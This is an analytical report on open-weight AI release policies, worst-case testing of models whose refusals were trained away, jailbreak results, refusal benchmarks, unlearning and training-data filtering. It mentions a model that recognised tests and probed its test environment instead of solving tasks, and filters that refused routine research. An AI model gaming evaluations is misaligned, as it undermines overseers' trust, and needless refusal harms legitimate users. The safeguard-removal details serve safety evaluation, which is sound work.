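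DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with two sets of models: the strongest that anyone can download, and the leading closed models available through a company's interface. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each area rather than using an overall benchmark ranking. A model with mediocre general abilities could therefore face the strictest rules because of its abilities in chemistry.

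| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least level with that model, but behind the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", protective measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least level with the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines |

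DeepSeek must also test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its own service. These tests reflect what a downloader would get more closely than xAI's answer limit does. But the model still refuses requests it was trained to refuse, so the results may understate what a modified copy could do.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives the fullest account of DeepSeek's procedure. Evaluators establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain those estimates are and why, and how much the release would add to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. At L2, DeepSeek prefers protections that still work after release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable,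 its options include pausing the release, substituting another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, law, policy and product. Inviting outside experts is optional. The company also requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. This is better than leaving the decision to a product team, but everyone with a vote may still work for a company that wants to release the model.

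DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews notes. DeepSeek promises to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to release the model, but it doesn't promise to publish the full safety-margin analysis for its strongest models. Outsiders would learn that DeepSeek had found the margin sufficient but couldn't check how large it was.

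By 4 December, the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the news site Guancha (观察者网) that relied on copies saved by social media users. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews described the policy on 6 December as if it were in force and did not mention that the document had gone. DeepSeek may be correcting the document or may have reconsidered the policy. The documentation for its next major model should help show which, because the policy would require it to include the promised statement about risks.

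Even a policy that stays online is voluntary. Nobody yet knows whether companies will follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer has built an open-weight model that scores 70% on WMDP biology and 80% on predicting protein toxicity. It refuses 90% of dangerous requests, whichever set the tester uses. The strongest existing open-weight model scores 85% on WMDP biology, and the best closed one scores 88%.

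To apply the four rules, we also assume that the screening trigger is the experts' score of 60.5% and that WMDP is the only evidence used to set DeepSeek's tier. A real assessment would use more tests.

| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 70% is above 60.5% | Closed testing by experts |
| Shanghai's biology line | (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.90 + 0.90) ÷ 4 = 57.5%, above 55% | Green zone |
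| xAI's August 2025 limit | The model answers 10% of requests, and the limit is 5% | No deployment yet |
| DeepSeek's tiers | 70% is below 85% | L1, standard release |

One rule calls for more tests, one blocks the model and two let it through. The developer could change some of these results without altering the model's knowledge. If further training raised the model's refusal rate to 97%, the model would meet xAI's limit and move further into Shanghai's green zone. If a downloader then removed all the refusals, the Shanghai score would fall to 12.5% and the model would answer everything. The screening result and the DeepSeek tier would not change in either case, because in this example they depend only on knowledge.

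A model's DeepSeek tier depends partly on how other models score, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year could be routine to release the next. If the best open-weight model scored 65% instead of 85%, our model would be L2. If the best closed model also scored only 68%, our model would be L3, and DeepSeek could not publish the weights without demonstrating a safety margin.

Small differences in score can also matter. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the strongest open model scored 71%, nobody could confidently say which model had more knowledge, yet their order would determine whether the new model gets a standard release or goes to a committee. DeepSeek's reliance on judgement may help here, since its experts can treat a near-tie as L2, but they can also treat it as L1.

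The screening rule is the most useful of the four for deciding whether to release the weights. It is the only one that treats a high knowledge score as a reason to collect better evidence, and the experts who run the closed tests can examine the model with its refusals removed. But the developer still has to make the hardest decision, which is what the experts would need to find for it to withhold the weights.

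### Whether accepted danger rises with each release

A relative rule like DeepSeek's can become more permissive without anyone deciding to relax it. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60% on some test of dangerous ability and the best closed model scores 80%. A developer builds a model that scores 70%, reviews it under L2 and publishes it. Before that release, a second developer's model that scores 68% would have needed a red-line analysis and committee approval, but it now falls under L1 because the best open-weight score has risen to 70%.

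The upper boundary moves the same way. A model that scores 82% is L3 while the best closed model scores 80%. When a closed model reaches 90%, the 82% model drops to L2, although it could do just as much harm as before.

The least cautious developer can move these boundaries for all the others. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, it probably raised the open-weight baseline in cybersecurity for everyone who uses such a comparison. A company with no release policy could do the same in biology. McCaslin and colleagues warned of this problem when they allowed developers to justify a release by comparison with a stronger model.

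At L2 and L3, DeepSeek's policy also requires the company to compare the model with red lines from a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the organisation Concordia AI. According to 观察者网, the red lines cover five kinds of unacceptable risk, each defined by where people use the model, who might cause harm and what the model enables them to do. These red lines need not move just because a competitor has released a stronger model, so they provide a partial check on release.

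This safeguard does not apply to L1, however. If one developer publishes a model that has already crossed a red line, the next model only has to be slightly weaker to qualify for standard release, even though it could also be well past that line. DeepSeek's ordinary assessment might still catch it, since the company says it will not proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the tier would no longer require the extra analysis.

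Fixed lines avoid this drift but have their own weakness. Every model in the Shanghai study had passed the expert score on WMDP biology, so a line based on that score alone would have treated all 18 alike. A developer whose competitors have all crossed the line without visible disaster will be tempted to ignore it or raise it. Raising it may be right if the original number was too cautious, but the line would then also follow the market, in larger and more contested steps.

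### The reply that only added risk matters

Defenders of relative rules can accept that the boundaries move and deny that this is a fault. On their view, a developer should consider only marginal risk, the difference that its own decision makes:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

If an attacker can already download a model that is better at every dangerous task, withholding a weaker one protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. Under a fixed threshold, the developer would have to withhold it anyway. This is a strong argument for treating a near-copy of an existing model leniently, and it explains why L1 needs only a standard assessment.

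DeepSeek uses two sets of reference models because a new open-weight model that only matched the leading closed ones would still add risk. It would add no new ability, but it would lack the protections of a closed service. It might also remove the head start of defenders with access to the closed models.

The argument holds only if the older model is better for an attacker in every respect that matters, and a tier based on a whole risk area can't guarantee this. DeepSeek, for example, puts chemical and biological risks in a single area. In the Shanghai tests, o4-mini scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in biology (87.7% to 85.2%) but lower in chemistry (71.8% to 79.4%). If o4-mini were the reference and the developer looked mainly at biology, Gemini would seem to offer an attacker nothing new, despite its higher chemistry score.

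The cost of running a model also matters. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, whereas Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion and can run on a good home computer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.5% on WMDP biology, 11 points less than DeepSeek-V3. But it may be the only usable model of the two for an attacker who can't afford the hardware for DeepSeek-V3 and doesn't want to send questions to a hosting company, so comparing scores alone could understate the concern it poses.

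The risk without publication is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what other developers will do. A company might argue that its own release changes nothing because a competitor will soon release something similar. Even if the competitor does, publishing first brings the danger forward by months that software companies can use to repair flaws and DNA suppliers can use to improve their screening. The competitor may be making the same argument, in which case each company is using the other's expected release to excuse its own.

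Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten releases raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.2 percentage points compared with the day before. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.2 points, but together they have raised the chance by 2 points without anyone having to justify the total. If developers measured from a fixed starting date instead, the tenth would have to count the full 2 points, including the 1.8 added by earlier releases.

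DeepSeek seems to have anticipated this, since its evaluators must record both the marginal and cumulative contributions of a release to risk. But the published accounts of the policy give no limit for either, so it is unclear whether a large cumulative figure can stop a release whose marginal figure is small. Applying the red-line analysis to L1 models as well would close much of the gap, and a developer could limit the extra work by reusing the analysis of the stronger model that set the reference. If that analysis had never been done, the developer would learn that its reference point was never shown to be safe.

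## Testing a model as its downloaders could change it

Under its policy, DeepSeek would test a model without the filters on its own service, but downloaders can also train the model to stop refusing, connect it to a search engine or teach it a subject it knows poorly. A score for the released version may therefore understate what the model could do after such changes.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model from August 2025, on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy outscored the experts.

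Testing of this kind is called worst-case testing: evaluators modify a model as a capable misuser might, and then measure what it can do.

### What evaluators add to an ordinary test

The simplest addition is to test the model with its refusals removed. Users need little skill to get such a model, because other people have already removed the refusals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that somebody has trained specifically to disable their safeguards.

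Evaluators can also give the model tools. When Meta tested its coding model CWM and three other open models, a tool for searching research papers greatly raised their scores on questions about published findings. Meta had loaded the tool with every paper the questions came from, so an ordinary web search would probably help less.

The most demanding addition is further training in the dangerous subject. This takes suitable data, computing power and people who know how to train models, and it may achieve little if the original developer has already trained the model extensively.

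### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues examined how capable a determined attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, and whether it would then be more capable than existing models.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this role themselves, using the system that trains the company's reasoning models. They first made a copy of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original. They then trained one version further in biology, with web browsing, and another in cybersecurity.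 The biology training included WMDP's public questions, so WMDP could not be used to test the result.

The main comparison was with o3, a leading closed model at the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was less capable than o3, it would presumably be below High too. The researchers also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

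In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of knowledge that specialists rarely write down, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other three tests. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task. On four SecureBio tests, including the VCT, it averaged about the same as o3.

The modified gpt-oss mostly had a small lead over the other open models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on the test of unwritten knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at finding protocol errors. On the SecureBio tests, it scored three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from 52 protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that are not online. Even the unmodified gpt-oss did significantly better on this test than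 the other open models.

Further training barely helped in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model completed an attack in any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had not refused any of these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and that browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too soon, and more training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these weaknesses.

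An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws in private, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

### From the results to a release

OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The case for release was that even the modified model was generally less capable than o3, and that other open models already had most of its abilities in biology.

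The comparison with open models is the stronger part of the case. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same further training, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. A fairer comparison would probably have shown a smaller lead for gpt-oss. However, Wallace and colleagues compared only test scores. They acknowledge that a model could be more useful to an attacker than its scores indicate if it is easier to run or train further than others.

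The comparison with o3 is more fragile because it relies on OpenAI having brought out nearly everything gpt-oss could do. The researchers say that their training data was fairly small and had gaps, and that their tools were basic. They also think an attacker might get better results by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Even without those gains, gpt-oss matched o3 on average in the SecureBio tests. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the safety margin may have been thin.

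The result will also become less reliable over time, because future attackers will have better training methods and tools and gpt-oss will still be available to them. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over three million a month. A developer relying on a worst-case test should therefore allow for better methods and tools after release, which is presumably why STREAM asks open-weight developers for longer forecasts than others.

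Wallace and colleagues did not consider a small marginal risk enough on its own to justify releasing a model, because such risks can add up over successive releases. They also expect that even small open-weight models could eventually reach the High capability level if progress continues.

OpenAI kept the modified weights private and published only a general account of the training. This was sensible, but outsiders therefore cannot verify much of the study.

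### Who else could afford such a study

A company that can build a model with trillions of parameters can probably afford to train it a little further. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta could all run something like OpenAI's study, but most university groups and small developers could not. OpenAI also had private biology data, material from its earlier browsing products and a stronger model of its own to help write training examples, all of which would be hard for others to buy.

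The full study may not be necessary, though. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. A developer on a small budget could test a version without refusals and with web search, and would probably find most of the danger that OpenAI found. This is only one result, from a model that had already been trained extensively. A less extensively trained model might gain more from further training in biology.

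Attackers have a cost advantage. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Evaluators have to try many methods before concluding that none works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

Meta left hostile training out of its May 2026 assessment of CWM for a reason other than cost. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption fits open weights poorly, because one expert can modify a model and upload the result, and a novice then only has to find it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* does call hostile training a valuable direction for future tests.

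Meta was more thorough in choosing tests. It combined public tests, such as WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, with private tests that are less likely to have leaked into training data. It developed two of the private tests with outside experts. One has 400 questions based on 60 detailed protocols for 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones.

The table compares CWM with gpt-oss-120b, as released, on four of the private tests.

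| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 101 text-only questions | 23.8% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 48.1% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 47.4% | 33.0% |
| Meta's protocol test | 43.6% | 50.3% | Not reported |

CWM was about level with the experts on the first three, but a downloader who wanted help with virology would do better to choose gpt-oss. Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add meaningful risk, which is probably right for biology. Further training would have to add about 17 points to CWM's VCT score just to match gpt-oss as released, and refusals cannot explain much of that difference because Meta saw few of them. Still, Meta's tests did not measure what further training could do. Its claim that CWM was consistently at or below the level of similar models is also slightly too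 strong, since CWM did better than Qwen3-Coder at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (17.7% to 12.5%).

The conclusion is less certain for cyberattacks, which are closer to what a coding model does well. With ten attempts at each task, CWM solved 10 of 40 public hacking puzzles, about as many as gpt-oss and Qwen3-Coder. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines. But Meta noticed that models sometimes described an attack in general terms instead of carrying it out, perhaps because of their safety training. Meta saw this in gpt-oss, although OpenAI had said that gpt-oss never refused its cyber tests. The two companies used slightly different versions of the model and different tasks, and they may also have counted refusals differently.

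### Testing a model through its developer's service

Outside evaluators often test an open-weight model through a hosted service, sometimes because the weights are not public yet. This lets them measure how the model responds to prompts, but not train it further.

DeepSeek paid for one such assessment of the August version of its flagship open-weight model. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published it in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and it had no power to revise or veto the findings. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, DeepSeek had also agreed not to review the findings or block their publication.

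These are good terms, similar to the ones SecureBio follows under AEF-1, but they don't remove every conflict of interest. Concordia may hope for more work from DeepSeek, and it helped write the framework of red lines that DeepSeek's release policy draws on. Still, the report contains criticism that DeepSeek would surely have preferred to leave out.

In biology, V4 Pro beat human baselines on some tests. Concordia thinks the model could lower the knowledge barrier for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It also had considerable knowledge of chemistry but was not the strongest of the models tested, which included Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas Concordia examined, which would point to the lightest of DeepSeek's release tiers.

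The safeguards gave more reason for concern. Concordia attacked them with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), which it adapted as it went, and the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model's protection against biological misuse therefore depends heavily on guardrails that a downloader can leave out. Stan reports that the American research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

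Concordia tested the model with and without the guardrails, which is useful for an open-weight model. But it only sent prompts and read replies through DeepSeek's programming interface, so its results describe what a persistent user could extract. Someone who trained the model further might extract more. On some behavioural tests, the model often recognised that it was being tested. It also sometimes searched for answers or looked for weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia found few exact shortcuts and checked its logs for such behaviour, but it advises caution in interpreting the affected results.

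The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 had less time and covered less. Moonshot made K3 available as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they published nothing about biology or chemistry.

One of the two main tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the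 41 flaws.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks, so removing its refusals would probably have changed the results little. Further training or a larger computing budget might have changed them more. The institutes capped each attempt on their simulated corporate network at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and an attacker with a private copy would have no such cap. They also estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate was less certain than those for other models. UK AISI planned to test K3 more fully once the weights were public.

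The four assessments differ in how closely they approach the worst case.

| Model | Who tested it | Fields relevant here | Treatment of refusals | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Biology, cyber | Removed by training | Yes |
| CWM | Meta | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Left in place, few observed | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Attacked with jailbreaks | No |
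| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber | Left in place, did not block the tasks | No |

Of the tests in the table, OpenAI's test of its own model went furthest, because OpenAI had the weights, the equipment and time before release. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that outside testing is automatically tougher. An outside evaluator with early access to the weights could have the same advantages and also be independent.

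### Why refusal tests answer a different question

Refusal tests measure a developer's policy on which requests a model should answer. SecureBio's BioTIER, for example, records only whether a model provides the substance of what someone asked for, not whether the answer is correct or useful. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) say in *BioTIER* that the score does not directly measure how much real-world help a model would give. They tested each model with single questions and no tools, and did not try to bypass its refusals.

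gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, the highest rate of any open-weight model. OpenAI had already shown that further training could bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. The 47.1% therefore describes what happens to people who use the model as released, including customers of many hosting companies. It is poor evidence about a determined attacker.

One permissive model can also make other models' refusals much less effective. DeepSeek-V3.1, another open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Marshall and colleagues found that using six models raised the total only to 388. A user who wants answers has little need to try several models, and a stricter refusal policy at one developer does little to stop that user. Judging the quality of the answers requires tests of knowledge such as the VCT.

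High refusal rates can also come from crude filters. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software, all with closed models. The benchmark has 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard, often in an attached data file. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed threats, apparently because they reacted to words like "pathogen" in the request.

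Most of those refusals came from the provider's filters, which block a request before it reaches the model. With GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only 4%. If a company published the weights of a model like this, people who downloaded it would no longer get most of the refusals, even if they didn't modify the model.

When a model fails to refuse a concealed hazard, the reason is also ambiguous. Its developer may allow it to help, or it may lack the skill to recognise what the data file contains. In the second case, a more capable model might refuse more often. Wintermute and colleagues found signs that models spotted more hazards when they could reason about the biology, but the filters left few cases to examine.

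### Agreeing on which changes to test

Worst-case tests, which examine a model after hostile training, are rare. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running such tests before release. They warned that without common tests of this kind, evaluators may miss dangerous abilities and developers may get good results with superficial safeguards.

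A common test would be difficult to write because there are many ways to alter a model, and a safeguard that survives one may fail against another. Even within a single method, the choice of data and duration can change the result. Nobody yet knows which combinations an evaluator must try, and trying them all would cost too much. Researchers also measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps, computing power or money, so the results of two studies may differ simply because one team put more effort into its attack.

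A practical first version could fix the budget for modifying the model. Every developer would report one score with refusals removed and search available, and another after a stated amount of further training. This would miss what an attacker with a larger budget could do, but small developers could run the test and readers could compare the results. STREAM's existing questions about versions, safeguards and computing limits would cover much of the reporting.

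Developers would also need to leave time for the tests. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages before a full open release. Moonshot effectively did this with K3, but planned a gap of only 11 days. During such a gap, a developer could give trusted evaluators the weights or let them train the model through its service. It could still cancel the release if they found something alarming.

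## Whether a shared test can reward removing dangerous knowledge

A developer that gets an alarming result before release could try to remove the dangerous knowledge instead of cancelling the release or going ahead regardless. A shared test can encourage this only if there is a practical way to lower the score that also makes the model safer. If it is easier to lower the score without removing the knowledge, some developers will probably do that.

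The main options are unlearning, which developers apply to a finished model, and filtering hazardous documents out of the training data.

### Unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called RMU alongside WMDP. Methods like it need two sets of text. The "forget" set contains papers on the hazardous subject, and further training disrupts how the model processes them. The "retain" set contains ordinary text, which the model should still handle normally.

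Researchers still judge new methods mainly by WMDP scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU in biology and cybersecurity on two small models, and slightly higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The ideal result by this standard is a WMDP score near 25%, the same as guessing, and no change on MMLU.

A model can come close to that ideal without losing any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that reduced Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% while lowering its MMLU score by less than one point. The method redirects the model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A company could use this in its own service, but the file that people download would still contain all of the model's original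 knowledge, and they could run it without the redirection.

Knowledge also often survives in models whose weights have changed. *REBEL* (2026) found that carefully chosen prompts could still bring out supposedly deleted knowledge from unlearned models that scored close to 25% on WMDP. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) adds that further training on the same subject can often recover it.

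If a developer cared only about its published WMDP score, unlearning would be close to ideal, because it takes fairly little compute, works on a finished model and barely affects general ability.

### Leaving the documents out of training

O'Brien and colleagues repaired WMDP's guessable questions to test the filtering of training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents on hazardous biology. The rest of the training was the same, so differences in knowledge should come from the filtering.

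The filter first flagged any document with at least two terms typical of WMDP's forget set, which contains 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents passed unflagged. An optional second stage used a small language model to check whether each flagged document really concerned hazardous biology.

The stronger filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. These made up 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a short final phase that used higher-quality text. The weaker filter did the same in the main phase but used the second stage in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of documents.

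Most of the documents the stronger filter removed were probably harmless. The team also built a milder filter, which removed a document only if the small model rated it more likely hazardous than not. That filter removed less than 1% of documents in the main phase.

The table gives the results for biology questions with the answer options hidden and for tests of general ability.

| Training data | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
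|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Stronger filter | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the biology questions. On the repaired multiple-choice questions, they lost eight or nine points but stayed well above 25%, so they may have retained some knowledge or used cues that the repair missed. General ability hardly changed. The weaker filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so that average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

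Filtering was also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that even their most compute-intensive version added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $12,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

A developer has to filter the training data before training begins. If a finished model gets a worrying score, the developer would have to retrain it from scratch to use filtering. A published score can therefore reward filtering mainly in the developer's next model, while unlearning can improve the current model's score.

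In a similar experiment reported by Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved its useful abilities. By the same measure, O'Brien's filters removed 42% to 50% of the lead on the repaired multiple-choice questions and nearly all of it when the answer options were hidden. A filter can therefore look half effective or almost completely effective depending on the question format.

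Commercial models are hundreds of times larger than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, and Moonshot's filter removed only a small part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Hacking probably depends more on general programming skill, which no developer of a coding model would want to remove.

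### How long the removal lasts

To see whether the filtered models could relearn the missing biology, O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test, because the forget set includes papers that WMDP's question writers used as sources. UK AISI, which took part in the study, says filtering can resist such training more than ten times as well as defences that developers add to a finished model. Those defences usually fail within a few hundred steps.

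One of them is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing on hazardous subjects. When first tested, the circuit-breaking models did slightly better than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the answer options were hidden. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

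Filtering has a different weakness, since the filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone supplied. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together.

Withstanding 10,000 training steps is impressive compared with earlier defences, but the computing is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the 305 million tokens as the most training needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text.

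O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing required would not stop an attacker, but they think the difficulty of finding good text might. Based on WMDP's cost of more than $200,000, they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. This estimate may be too high, because the $200,000 also paid for writing thousands of questions, and the papers in the forget set came from a public database. It may also be too low, because WMDP's papers are deliberately milder than truly dangerous material, which would take more expertise to recognise and collect.

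### Models of DNA and proteins

Some AI models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release the models' weights, and their usual safeguard is to filter the training data. For the DNA model Evo 2, developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. For the protein model ESM3-open, they left out a large set of viral proteins.

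In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced the BioRiskEval tests and used them to check whether Evo 2's filter would last. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the viruses the filter had excluded, then tested it on a related virus they had held back.

When the training data included close relatives of the held-back virus, the model needed only 50 steps, less than an hour on one H100, to predict that virus about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Distant relatives helped much less. The model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a sequence) fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps in one experiment and had not fallen significantly after 2,000 in another.

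The researchers also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours on one H100 GPU. The later score was close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

Wei and colleagues also argue that Evo 2 already had some of the knowledge without being retrained. They fitted a simple statistical formula to the model's internal signals and got a correlation of 0.159. This overstates what Evo 2 knew, because the same method got about 0.10 from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that was not trained on DNA sequences. Roughly two-thirds of the result therefore did not require a DNA model.

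None of these abilities is strong. Wei, Siegel and Henderson say in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse. Parts of the filtering were easy to reverse, but reversing them did not make Evo 2 a practical weapon.

The study also could not show how much the filter had achieved, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, solved this problem by training matched models with and without viral proteins in the training data. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

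Filtering worked selectively, and its effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. The plausible range for the 36% figure is wide, from 13% to 60%.

The filter's protection was uneven. On the test of predicting missing parts of a protein, most of the loss in performance involved viruses that infect humans but are not among the pathogens that worry specialists most. An average over all viruses would therefore overstate how well the filter protects against the most worrying pathogens.

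Training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. Retraining a model about a fifth of that size cost around $15. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But if the cost grew in proportion to size, retraining a model 100 times larger than the largest one would still take only about $8,000 of computing.

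Even training on permitted data restored some of the ability. After the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its original gap in predicting viral mutations shrank by between a third and two-thirds, depending on the test. Training on harmless text had no such effect on O'Brien's language models.

### Why filtering looks stronger in language models

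The studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with defences that fail almost immediately, while Maiwald and colleagues compare it with what an attacker can afford. The amount of computing in the two attacks was actually similar. A standard estimate is six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of training. For O'Brien's models, this gives:

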